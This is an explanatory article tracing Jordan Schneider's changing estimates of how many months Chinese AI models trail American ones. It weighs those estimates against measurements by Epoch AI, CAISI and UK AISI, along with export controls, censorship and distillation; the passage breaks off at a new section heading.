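# Jordan Schneider's estimates of how far China lags the United States in AI

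## How the gap is measured, and Schneider's view before ChatGPT

Jordan Schneider is the founder and editor-in-chief of ChinaTalk, a podcast, newsletter and small research group that covers China and technology. He studied history at Yale and worked at the hedge fund Bridgewater. In 2017 he moved to Beijing for a master's degree at Peking University, then took a job at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou. He publicly estimates how far the best Chinese AI models trail the best American ones, usually in months.

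Schneider's estimates reach Washington largely because of who comes on his show, ChinaTalk. Its episode list shows that Jake Sullivan appeared in October 2019, about a year before Joe Biden picked him as national security adviser. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, appeared in *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025. He named the small group that pressed for limits on chip sales to China and told Schneider that most of them had been on the podcast. When the limits came out, CSET, a Georgetown University centre on security and technology, referred its readers to a Schneider interview for an "excellent in-depth recap". This is evidence that Schneider reaches policymakers, but it doesn't show that any official changed a decision because of a number he gave.

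Schneider is mostly an interviewer. In 2023 he described his role to students as "trying to spotlight and interrogate the best and most thoughtful writing" on Chinese technology (Yale Daily News, 2023). Much of what ChinaTalk publishes is therefore his guests' opinion, and their estimates of the gap are not his own.

### Counting the months

To work out a lag, an analyst takes the best Chinese model available today and finds the date on which an American model first performed that well. The lag is the time that has passed since. In symbols, let C(t) be the level of the best Chinese model at date t, and A(x) the date on which an American model first reached level x. Then:

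L(t) = t − A(C(t))

An example with invented scores and dates shows how the figure works. Suppose American models score 60 on a test on 1 July of year one, 70 on 1 January of year two and 80 on 1 July of year two. Chinese labs release one model in April of year two and another in October.

| Date in year two | Event | Best Chinese score | Date an American model first reached that score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
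| 1 April | Chinese model scores 60 | 60 | 1 July, year one | 9 months |
| 1 July | American model scores 80 | 60 | 1 July, year one | 12 months |
| 30 September | No release | 60 | 1 July, year one | 15 months |
| 1 October | Chinese model scores 80 | 80 | 1 July, year two | 3 months |

Without a Chinese advance, the lag grows by a month every month, then drops sharply on the day of a strong Chinese release. A correct estimate would be 15 months on 30 September and three months a day later. The size of the drop depends on how good the new model is. An October score of 70 would have reduced the lag only to nine months, where it stood in April.

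The American release on 1 July doesn't immediately change the lag. It only raises the level the next Chinese model has to reach. How long China *will* need to match the newest American model is a forecast, and that number jumps when an American lab pulls ahead. People who quote a gap in months often don't specify which of the two they mean.

In July 2026, Schneider told Sebastian Mallaby in *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, that Chinese models were five or six months behind. Two months earlier, he had put the gap at 9 to 12 months. If Chinese labs had made no progress since then, the gap would have grown to 11 to 14 months. Taken literally, the two estimates therefore imply that Chinese labs covered five to nine months' worth of American progress in two months. But he named no test, and measuring the gap differently could also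 have changed the number.

### Three meanings of "behind"

A lag in months describes how good the best system is, but not how many people can use it.

That depends on computing power, or compute, meaning the specialised chips on which companies train AI models and run them for customers. A country could have a model almost as good as its rival's and still lack the chips to run it for many users. Schneider therefore prefers to compare the two sides' total compute, a ratio that a strong model release does not change.

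"Behind" can also refer to diffusion, or how far AI has spread through the economy. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese AI, argued on the podcast in May 2023 that China is much weaker at spreading new technology than at inventing it, so comparisons that count only inventions overstate its strength. Schneider's episode notes in *ChinaTalk* quote the paper at length.

Buchanan divides the contest somewhat differently, into building the best models, winning users around the world, and getting the technology into the armed forces and intelligence agencies. As a warning, he cites the tank, which Britain and France invented during the First World War and Germany used to better effect at the start of the Second. Schneider took up the point in their ChinaTalk conversation, qualifying his emphasis on chips. Even with two or three times as much compute, he said, America could not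 rely on having more data centres, because the other side might use what it had more inventively.

### The October 2022 export controls

US policy acts most directly on compute. On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration announced rules that stop American designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling China their high-end AI chips, according to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. The rules also require a licence to send equipment to Chinese factories that make advanced chips, and for Americans to help run or supply those factories. They also cover some foreign goods made with American technology.

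Three weeks earlier, Sullivan had explained the reasoning behind them. Washington had previously been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but it now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in a few of them, including advanced chips.

Schneider responded to the controls in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf*, an interview with a trade lawyer and former export-control official published on 11 October, seven weeks before ChatGPT. He summarised the official case as a fear of what advanced chips could do for missile design and hypersonic weapons, then suggested another reading, that America only wanted a long-term economic edge. Wolf replied that nothing in the rule pointed to a purely economic motive. Schneider also pressed him on enforcement and on whether Chinese firms could find substitutes for American technology.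 At this point Schneider treated compute mainly as a matter of weapons and industrial strength, and he did not describe the controls as a way to keep Chinese chatbots a certain number of months behind.

### What Schneider thought before ChatGPT

The clearest account of Schneider's early view is his own recollection from July 2026. When Mallaby asked how big the gap was, Schneider began with conversations he had "even like five years ago", so around 2021. The idea in those conversations was that the two countries would end up roughly even in data and algorithms (the methods labs use to build and train models), so the long-run outcome would depend on compute.

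He explained why he expected the first two to even out. A rival can steal a finished model or copy the methods behind it. Data does not stay scarce either, since companies can pay China's many educated people to label it, as American companies do. Both countries also have good scientists. A country's gains from AI would then depend on how much AI it can run, which is determined by its chips.

Schneider gave this account five years later, in loose terms. He remembered discussing an idea, which is weaker evidence than a published claim or a forecast. He also brought it up when the gap in model quality had just narrowed, and the argument that a lag in months matters less than chips was especially useful to anyone who still thought America was well ahead.

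ChinaTalk's output from those years only partly supports him. The show began in 2017 as ChinaEconTalk, and on 3 October 2018 it ran an episode with Ding on how China compared with the rest of the world in AI. According to ChinaTalk's notes, they discussed the links between technology companies and government targets, military uses, and the ethics of AI in policing. The AI episodes of 2019 covered subjects such as ethics in East Asia and the position of Chinese researchers abroad. ChinaTalk also ran an interview about China's semiconductor industry that year, but in its notes it did not present chips as what would decide an AI race.

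By the second half of 2022, the emphasis of *ChinaTalk* episodes had shifted towards compute. In September, Paul Scharre of the Washington think tank CNAS discussed, among other things, supply chains as a form of arms control. Later that month, Greg Allen, a former Pentagon official, discussed how advanced China's AI was. Notes by Schneider (2022) in *ChinaTalk* list two episodes on the chip controls after the October rules, then one in November on whether export controls would work for AI at all. This shift fits his recollection, although episode topics are not a stated position, and these episodes came about a year after the conversations he remembers.

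No estimate in months by Schneider from before ChatGPT has turned up. The episode notes for late 2017 to 2018, August 2019 to January 2020, and May to December 2022 contain none. The notes are short summaries of long conversations, so he may well have given a number in an episode, but there is no early figure to check his later ones against.

The closest written match to the remembered view came on 22 February 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT's release. In *AI Compute 101*, Welch and Schneider (2023) introduced an interview by listing the "AI triad" of data, algorithms and computing power and asking how to make sense of compute's "outsized role". In the introduction, they assumed that compute matters most, but they did not claim that data and algorithms would even out between China and America.

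Schneider's recollection is believable because people around him were already arguing something close to it. Buchanan published an article in *Foreign Affairs* in the summer of 2020 urging Washington to stop worrying about data and pay attention to computing power. He told ChinaTalk that he had been convinced by the "scaling laws", researchers' finding that models improve in a predictable way as developers train them with more compute. His article appeared about a year before the conversations Schneider describes. The argument was probably not original to Schneider, and he doesn't claim that it was.

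### PanGu and Wu Dao 2.0

Chinese labs were meanwhile producing their own large language models, which would have been an obvious occasion for an early estimate. The standard of comparison was GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, and it had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. No comment by Schneider has been found on PanGu-α or Wu Dao 2.0, the best-known Chinese answers to GPT-3.

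Huawei and its partners released PanGu-α in April 2021. It had about 200 billion parameters, more than GPT-3. In the AI newsletter *Import AI 247*, Jack Clark described it as China's own GPT-3 and noted that the team had used Huawei's chips, but had trained the largest version on far less text than OpenAI had used. According to *Recent Trends in China’s Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023), a survey of 26 Chinese models, the PanGu team stopped training after 40 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The training used 796 petaFLOP/s-days of computation, little more than a fifth of the 3,650 used for GPT-3.

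Wu Dao 2.0 drew more attention. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed institute, announced it in June 2021 with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* described its design as similar to Google's "mixture of experts", in which a gating network passes each input to specialised parts of a larger model. Since only some of those parts work on a given input, the total parameter count is a poor guide to ability. Ding and Xiao also found that Wu Dao 2.0 was a family of separate models, although press reports implied it was a single all-purpose system. They noted that its test results were not necessarily comparable with GPT-3's and that no paper clearly described the 1.75-trillion-parameter version.

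Anyone who wanted a lag in months in 2021 could have reached very different answers from the dates in that survey:

- By parameter count, PanGu-α passed GPT-3 after 11 months.
- By training compute, the first Chinese model in the survey to pass GPT-3 was Yuan 1.0, from the server maker Inspur, in October 2021. That makes the lag between 16 and 17 months.
- On SuperGLUE, an English-language test of understanding, Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 set a new record in July 2021, so on that test there was no lag at all.

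Parameter count has held up worst of the three. In 2022 Google's DeepMind showed with its Chinchilla model that more training data may help as much as a bigger model, and the race to build larger models slowed. Ding and Xiao judged that the top Chinese models were not far behind the best Western ones, though they stressed how hard it was to compare models trained mostly in different languages.

These models are mixed evidence for the view Schneider remembers. Chinese teams were assembling big datasets and reproducing Western designs within a year or so, much as he says people expected. A lack of compute held some of them back even before the export controls. PanGu was one example, and another was PLUG, which Alibaba trained for 35 days instead of the planned 120. But the shortage was not general, since Inspur found enough chips to exceed GPT-3's training compute. Teams usually used Nvidia's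 chips, and only three of the 26 projects explicitly reported doing without them. In October 2022, Washington cut off sales of the best ones to China.

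## A wide American lead: 2023 to mid-2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by February every major Chinese technology company was working on a chatbot. In July 2026, Schneider told Mallaby that since ChatGPT's release the American lead had shrunk from 18 months to nine, grown to 12, and then shrunk to perhaps six.

### The 18-month figure

Schneider gave the number in passing, as a recollection, without naming the models he was comparing or the month he meant. No known statement of his from 2023 or the first half of 2024 includes it or any other precise figure. He often talked about Chinese AI in that period, but mostly about why China was behind and whether it would stay behind.

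In June 2023 Ding told the magazine *Asterisk*, in *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, that Chinese labs had matched GPT-3 about one and a half to two years after its release. He based this on his survey with Xiao of 26 Chinese models, judging them by performance, not size. Schneider's 18 months is the bottom of that range, and he may have got the number from Ding, whom he had on ChinaTalk that year. But Ding's range is for GPT-3, so it is little help in estimating how long China would need to match ChatGPT. Ding thought Baidu's Ernie Bot, the leading Chinese rival, fell short on many language benchmarks.

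Some estimates were higher. According to *The Sino-American tech race*, a 2023 article, well-informed people put China two or three years behind in building foundation models, the large general-purpose models that underlie chatbots. A mid-2023 *Foreign Affairs* article put the lag at "years, not months".

ChinaTalk tested that last claim five months later. In *Putting China's Top LLMs to the Test*, the anonymous contributor L-Squared and ChinaTalk editor Irene Zhang compared the newest Chinese models with the best Western ones. They found that Kimi, from the start-up Moonshot AI, came near GPT-4 in some respects, and they doubted that China was years behind. GPT-4 had then been public for about eight months. Schneider did not write the article, but he recommended it to listeners that December in the notes to *US-China Tech in 2023*, a review of the year with the writer Kevin Xu.

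Eighteen months is therefore a reasonable estimate for the GPT-3 generation. It may already have been too high by the end of 2023, though by how much depends on what Kimi couldn't do. There is no sign that Schneider made the estimate at the time, so it doesn't count as a correct forecast.

In *GPTs and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* (Schneider and Hauser, 2023), Ding described how Americans had overestimated Soviet science and then Japanese industry. Schneider replied that this history should make people humble about the consensus in 2023, since things could turn out very differently.

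### Data

Before ChatGPT, many people expected data to be China's great strength. Roach (2023), an economist who taught a course on China at Yale, described the assumption that abundant data and weak privacy protection would give China a lasting advantage. This was true for some kinds of AI. The Chinese government gave surveillance data to companies such as SenseTime and Megvii, which used it to build excellent facial-recognition systems. But chatbots learn from huge quantities of text, which surveillance cameras don't supply.

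In *China's ChatGPT Fever*, published in February, Zhang (2023) translated an article by Xiao Fang, a reporter at the Chinese business outlet Jiemian. Xiao argued that platforms kept their Chinese text to themselves or put it behind paywalls, and that much of what remained was junk. Xiao cited a professor's figures for the world's top 10 million websites, on which English made up 60.4% of the content and Chinese 1.4%.

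In bracketed comments, Schneider wrote "So much for China's 'data advantage'" after the passage on paywalls, but disagreed with Xiao's later argument that a poor internet would produce confused chatbots. His hunch was that the quality of discussion in a language would not determine how good models in that language were.

The same article contained some support for the hunch. ChatGPT had written a fake government notice about traffic rules that fooled many people in Hangzhou. Schneider pointed out that the human feedback OpenAI used to refine ChatGPT had been entirely in English. Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, had said it was "almost exclusively" in English and that nobody knew why the training carried over to other languages. If skills do carry over, a Chinese lab can learn from the English internet as well as the Chinese one.

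The hunch has held up better than Xiao's pessimism. By July 2026 Schneider was calling data a "wash" between the two countries. The evidence is indirect, mainly that Chinese models improved anyway. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) singled out compute as what was holding Chinese labs back, and considered whether distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, could make up for the shortage. Distillation would help with data too, because a lab that trains on an American model's answers depends less on data from Chinese websites.

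### Censorship

Schneider took censorship more seriously. On 24 February 2023 he began a Twitter thread by saying that the Chinese Communist Party was a surprising obstacle to China's leadership in AI. He reprinted the post in the newsletter *ChatXiPT, Tweets of the Week, Three Body Problem, Trudeau Troubles* (2023).

A week after the thread, Schneider made the case at length in *China's Censors Are Afraid of What Chatbots Might Say*, a *Foreign Policy* article written with Nicholas Welch, a colleague at ChinaTalk (Welch and Schneider, 2023). They argued that China's censorship would soon conflict with its ambitions in AI. The party cared more about controlling information than about innovation, they wrote, and this might "dramatically hinder" both the development of chatbots and their release to the public. In their view, Xi Jinping would have to choose between keeping up in technology and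 avoiding unrest in the short term. They thought China would probably end up "a pace behind the West", an estimate too vague to check.

Ding explained to *Asterisk* how the damage might happen. Chinese rules make companies responsible for keeping content on their services politically acceptable. Training can make a chatbot avoid forbidden subjects most of the time but not always, so a Chinese company would also have to filter the answers, which OpenAI did not have to do. Ding called this a huge burden. He expected companies to turn to business software, where a stray remark about Tiananmen Square matters less. He also expected Beijing to soften the draft rules on training data that it had published in April 2023.

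In practice the rules did less harm than the *Foreign Policy* article had suggested. L-Squared, interviewed for The Cognitive Revolution's *Inside China's AI Ecosystem*, described them as onerous on paper but loosely enforced up to then. ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* tested four Chinese models, comparing where possible the uncensored version on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, with the version regulators had approved for use in China. The testers asked each model whether the facts supported seven political statements, then asked open questions in English and Chinese, including one that invited criticism of China's semiconductor policy. Censorship limited what the models would say but did not ruin the quality of their answers, and the best models were close behind ChatGPT. The test could not show how much engineering time had gone into meeting the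 censors' demands.

Those demands continued, and Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues still described compliance as a complex problem for companies that run chatbots in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026). Semafor reported in *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) that the authorities had removed nearly a million pieces of AI-generated content in three months, and that some officials feared too much regulation would leave China in the second tier. Censorship also helps Chinese labs commercially, because Beijing blocks Western chatbots. Schneider told Mallaby that the labs could earn money in this protected market, although some Chinese users get round the block.

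Schneider's own view changed a good deal. In the same conversation he described Beijing's attitude to AI models from 2018 to 2025 as "benign neglect", saying officials cared mainly about whether the models would discuss Tiananmen. He counted 15 or 20 Chinese companies building models. That is hard to reconcile with the collision he and Welch had warned of. They had written only that censorship "may" hold China back. Chinese models did remain behind, but there is little sign that censorship was the main reason.

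### Fast following and the "GPU poor"

If data and censorship weren't going to keep China far behind, the American lead depended on how quickly Chinese labs could copy American advances. Schneider was already thinking about this in February 2023, when he interviewed the researcher Lennart Heim and the historian Chris Miller for *AI Compute 101*. He pointed to Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose developers had published the model. Many outside programmers had improved it, and within months it could run on an iPhone. He wondered whether so many people working on an open model could make up for having less money than OpenAI and DeepMind. Heim thought this was roughly right but said that training such a model still took vastly more computing power than running it.

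A year later he discussed the question with Shawn Wang and Alessio Fanelli, who host the AI engineering podcast *Latent Space*. He called the audio version *Can China Fast Follow on AI Forever*. The transcript, *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024), appeared on 12 August 2024, but they spoke early that year, when the guests were still waiting for Llama 3, the open-weight model that Meta released in April.

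Schneider asked whether a government could keep pace if it stole the finished GPT-4 and read OpenAI's emails for a few months. Wang thought it couldn't, because it would also need the right code and the hard-won knowledge of how to run thousands of chips together. Fanelli added that GPT-4 was already about two years old, and that a thief could probably not buy enough chips to serve more than 30,000 to 50,000 customers. Schneider said that Huawei had done well at catching up in routers, but that copying jet engines had gone less well because so much of the skill lies in making them. He didn't say which case AI would resemble. By July 2026 he was much surer that rivals could steal or copy most of what they needed, apart from the chips.

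In the same conversation, Schneider forecast that if the export controls worked as the Biden administration hoped, one could think of China as "a nation of GPU poors", perhaps by 2026 or 2027. GPUs are the chips used for AI, and the GPU-poor have too few of them to train or run the largest models. Instead, they do work that needs less computing power, such as adapting an existing model to a narrow task. Schneider said whole companies would turn to this less glamorous work and would continue "to only lag a few months or years" behind the leading Western labs.

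Almost any outcome in which China failed to catch up would fit "a few months or years", but the word "only" shows that Schneider was picturing a country that was short of chips and still stayed fairly close.

His guests were more pessimistic about followers, although they were discussing open and closed models in general, not China. Wang said that no open model came close to the original GPT-4 and that the gap was widening. He thought the big labs were looking for major changes in how models are built, while developers with few GPUs made small improvements to known techniques. Fanelli doubted that open-source developers would be the ones to reach human-level AI. Schneider wrote in his notes to the episode that there would probably always be some gap between closed and open models, a weaker claim than saying it would grow.

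Both Schneider and Wang thought well of the Chinese labs. Schneider had tried several of their models and said he was "impressed with the performance". Wang ranked DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and the developers of the Yi model alongside the major American labs. He said the selling point of Chinese models used to be that they handled both Chinese and English, but now they were simply good at coding and general use.

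The six-month lag Schneider reported in July 2026 is more consistent with his picture than with a widening gap. The "GPU-poor" label also proved accurate for at least some companies. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

### Talent

Schneider thought a chip shortage might also make it harder for China to attract AI researchers. At NeurIPS, a major AI research conference, he had been struck by how many researchers were speaking Mandarin. Many of them could work in either country. He told Wang and Fanelli that if Huawei still couldn't make enough good chips by 2025 or 2026, engineers at Baidu or Tencent would have little to work with. That would be "another factor" for researchers deciding whether to stay in America or go home to join a start-up.

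Ding had seen a different problem in how Chinese labs were run. Alibaba's and Tencent's researchers had to meet commercial targets, so they pursued a new kind of model only after someone else had shown that it worked. He had found no equivalent of OpenAI's use of human feedback in the 26 Chinese models, and suspected that the technique required know-how that published papers don't convey.

New companies avoided some of this. Schneider remarked in early 2024 that start-ups with perhaps a hundred million dollars each had upstaged Baidu. DeepSeek, one of the labs they discussed, faced hardly any commercial pressure. By Schneider's account, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, was still telling investors in 2026 that he was running a science lab and didn't want to hear about business models.

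DeepSeek had no obvious trouble recruiting engineers either. TBPN Digest's *Jordan Schneider on ChinaTalk* (2025), a summary of a March interview, reports that nearly all its engineers were under 30 and had studied at top Chinese universities. Earlier generations of such students would have gone to America. Schneider attributed the change to rising wages in China, growing anti-Asian feeling during Donald Trump's first term, and then Covid, which stopped people travelling. An interviewee in *Topology of "China AI"* claimed that China has far more engineers than North America for the infrastructure work behind AI models, though the core research teams are of similar size.

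A lack of talent evidently did not stop DeepSeek. It is harder to tell whether the chip shortage kept other engineers in America. Schneider's prediction was about people deciding whether to return to China, but most of DeepSeek's engineers had trained there.

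## From DeepSeek to Kimi K3: the lag shrinks, grows and shrinks again, 2024 to 2026

On 27 November 2024, about two months before DeepSeek became world news, ChinaTalk published a translation of Liang's July interview with a Chinese business outlet. In the introduction to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Schneider and his colleagues called the company "the Chinese AI lab to watch". DeepSeek had just shown a preview of R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. They wrote that R1 beat o1, OpenAI's model of the same kind, on several reasoning tests.

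Liang thought China was still behind. He estimated that the best Chinese labs needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. Weaker model designs and training methods doubled the compute they needed, and getting less out of their data doubled it again. He said the real gap was between originality and imitation, rather than the one or two years people often cited.

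Schneider gave his own view in a bracketed note on Liang's account of how a young researcher's idea led to a design that greatly reduced the memory a model needs. Improving chip manufacturing takes a PhD and years in industry, Schneider wrote, but a "really sharp and hungry 20something" can improve AI algorithms, and China has many of them. Early that year he had left open whether AI would be easy to copy, like routers, or hard, like jet engines. By November he was leaning towards easy, at least for algorithms.

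### Were regular listeners surprised?

In the show notes for a January 2025 ChinaTalk episode with Heim and Miller, Schneider described Chinese labs' progress in algorithms as "surprising to everyone but regular ChinaTalk listeners!" Heim said in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute* that the gap had narrowed slightly during 2024 and that this had surprised many people.

The boast is partly fair. Besides the translation, ChinaTalk ran two more articles on DeepSeek before R1's full release on 20 January, and listeners had heard Wang rank it alongside the big American labs. Schneider, Zhang and colleagues wrote in *DeepSeek the view from China* (2025) that even China's AI community had rarely mentioned DeepSeek before December 2024. That is hard to reconcile with Liang's interview, which was partly about a price war DeepSeek had started in May 2024, prompting ByteDance,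 Alibaba and other large companies to cut their prices.

But regular listeners had heard the opposite view too. In a comment to ChinaTalk under the translation, a guest from October 2023 admitted having said on the show that China "would be lagging for a while". Schneider himself had warned in 2023 that censorship might hold Chinese chatbots back. Listeners had good reason to know that DeepSeek was a strong lab, but not how quickly the gap would close.

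### Reactions to R1

Schneider gave no figure for the gap in the two long interviews he recorded just after R1 came out. His guests did.

The first was Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI. He said in Schneider's *DeepSeek and the Future of AI Competition with Miles Brundage* (2025) that R1 had followed o1 by about two months. The gap was closer to four months counting from OpenAI's first preview of o1 in September 2024. Both figures measure how long DeepSeek took to copy one new technique. Brundage expected OpenAI to move on to better reasoning models faster than DeepSeek could, because OpenAI had far more chips.

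About a week later Schneider spoke to Kevin Xu for ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*. Xu said that AI developers were "maybe six months, nine months ahead of each other", though he was contrasting AI with chipmaking and not measuring China's lag. He also thought Chinese labs would have got much further without the export controls.

Schneider was more interested in what R1 meant for those controls. He asked Brundage whether Washington would need a more explicit case for them if fast following continued. He had always found the Biden administration "somewhat disingenuous" in defending them on purely military grounds, since AI would also affect economic growth. With Xu, he pointed out that DeepSeek could get many more chips by partnering with a Chinese technology giant, even if the controls stayed in place or tightened. He plainly expected DeepSeek to remain a serious competitor, but he gave no estimate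 in months.

### Eighteen, nine, 12, six

Schneider put numbers on the lag a year and a half later, in the conversation with Mallaby, which the Council on Foreign Relations published on 28 July 2026. He gave the sequence of 18, nine, 12 and "maybe now down to six months", as well as his two recent estimates of nine to 12 months in late May and five or six in late July.

Schneider did not date the earlier steps. The nine-month figure could refer to the period after R1, and Xu's "nine months" is the closest remark from that time, but Schneider didn't connect the figure to R1 or any other model.

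Epoch AI has measured the gap since 2023 with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. Up to December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. Schneider's estimates of nine and 12 months fall within that range, but his estimate of 18 months, which fits the GPT-3 generation better, is above it.

The same data support his claim that the lag grew again. Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning model scored 145.3 in July 2025. Three later Chinese releases, from Alibaba in September, Moonshot in November and DeepSeek in December, scored between 144.6 and 145.3. Over those months the best American score rose from about 147 to 154. If no other Chinese model did better, the lag grew by more than four months between late July and early December. The margins of error are about three points or more either way, so there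 could have been a small Chinese improvement that the index didn't detect.

For spring 2026 there is a measurement from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind. It used a method from school testing, in which each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance of success depends on the difference:

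P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated model abilities from the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then compared the progress of the best American and Chinese models. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On CAISI's scale, every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times DeepSeek V4's.

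V4's estimated lag depended heavily on the choice of tests. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI included tests it had kept private, which no developer could have trained for, and found V4 closer to GPT-5, then eight months old.

GPT-5 came out in August 2025. If Chinese labs had made no further progress, the lag would have reached nine and a half months by late May, near the low end of Schneider's estimate of 9 to 12 months. But on 29 May Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch compared types of model rather than countries, but the leading open-weight models were Chinese, which suggests that Schneider's May figure was too high by Epoch's measure.

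### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Zhipu had released GLM-5.2 by June, and Moonshot released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July. That month, Aqib Zakaria, a staff writer, said in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* that the two Chinese releases had shattered Americans' "illusion" that they were pulling further ahead in the quality and size of their models. Schneider gave his lower estimate within days.

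By some rankings, Kimi K3 had almost closed the gap. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). In a broader ranking by Artificial Analysis, it trailed those two models but beat GPT-5.5, released in the spring. That implies a lag of a few months at most.

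Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, he wrote that Kimi K3 had overturned the conventional estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap. The headline put the new gap at a couple of weeks.

Tests of hacking ability showed longer lags. Import AI (2026) reported results from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which compared open-weight models with closed ones on 70 narrow cybersecurity tests. GLM-5.2 performed most like Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 4.3 months earlier. The lag for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It was somewhat longer on tasks that require many steps.

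| Period | Estimate by | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, many tests | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Most of 2025 | UK AISI | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, many tests | 4 months on average |
| April 2026 | CAISI | Chinese and American models, five subjects | About 8 months |
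| Late May 2026 | Schneider | No test named | 9 to 12 months |
| Spring to early summer 2026 | UK AISI | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Late July 2026 | Schneider | No test named | 5 or 6 months |

Schneider's July estimate of the lag is in line with the UK results and longer than Kimi K3's general rankings suggest. But the fall from May to July looks too steep, because the UK institute had already found DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, no more than seven months behind in hacking. Schneider's May estimate may have been too pessimistic about China, which would explain part of the drop.

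### "Still pre-Mythos"

Schneider did not share Fedasiuk's view that China had caught up. When Zakaria suggested that China might be closer than people thought to a model like Anthropic's Mythos, Schneider told ChinaTalk that "Kimi is still pre-Mythos". Mythos had alarmed the White House in April because it was good at breaking into computer systems. Schneider said Kimi K3 could not easily hack the systems that had not yet been secured against Mythos.

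The remark only rules out a lag in hacking of less than about three months. It fits a lag of five or six months, because a Chinese model that far behind in mid-July would match the best American models of January or February, before Mythos. It also fits a lag of four months, or of ten.

Government testers confirmed that Kimi was well behind the best American models. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two agencies asked it to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. Kimi never built the most serious kind, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated break-in to a company network, Kimi completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and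 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

The testers gave no lag in months, but a rough one can be worked out. Kimi K3 was worse at hacking than Mythos, a model from April, but better than GLM-5.2, which was about level with Opus 4.6, from February. That puts it between three and a little over five months behind, although the underlying tests differ and the estimate of Kimi's overall hacking ability comes from a single set of tasks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* suggests a similar lag. At the end of 2025, every model Irregular had run on its test of long cyberattacks scored zero. Closed models first solved some of the test in early 2026, and Kimi K3 had now done so too.

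Schneider's estimate of five or six months is therefore reasonable for hacking, though perhaps slightly long. The results also show that a lag of a few months can mean a large gap in ability when American models are improving quickly.

### The distillation dispute

Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, explained Kimi's progress by accusing Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argued that Kimi's weak hacking results supported the accusation. They would fit it if Kimi had learned general skills from Claude's answers but little about hacking, because Claude refuses many hacking requests. But a lab that had simply put less effort into hacking would get similar results.

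Schneider treated distillation as part of the explanation. He told ChinaTalk that Chinese labs could keep fast following if they could distil and had good researchers, creative ideas and enough compute for training. When Mallaby objected that "everybody distills everybody", including American companies, Schneider argued that it matters who does the copying, since his brother could take $20 from his wallet but a stranger on the subway couldn't. This answer left open how much distillation had helped.

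The timing is also hard to explain by distillation alone. Distillation was already under discussion in January 2025, when Schneider asked Brundage whether anyone with a leading model's outputs could "piggyback off them". If Chinese labs were already doing this while the lag grew in late 2025, then either they got much better at it by the summer of 2026 or something else changed. Zakaria suggested that Chinese companies may have been renting chips in Malaysia. More efficient training, which Liang had made a priority in 2024, is another possible explanation. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, Lambert (2026) was still discussing with a researcher from Epoch AI in September whether distillation explained the gap.

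### August to December 2026

No newer estimate by Schneider has turned up. Thompson (2026) consulted him and other experts in September for *How China Thinks About AI*, but Schneider's published answer was about how science fiction had shaped the people building AI in the West.

No measurement of the lag from after the summer has been found. On 27 November, Ahmed (2026) forecast in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. A lag of nine months would be a return to the lower end of the range Schneider gave for May.

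## Why Schneider counts chips instead of months

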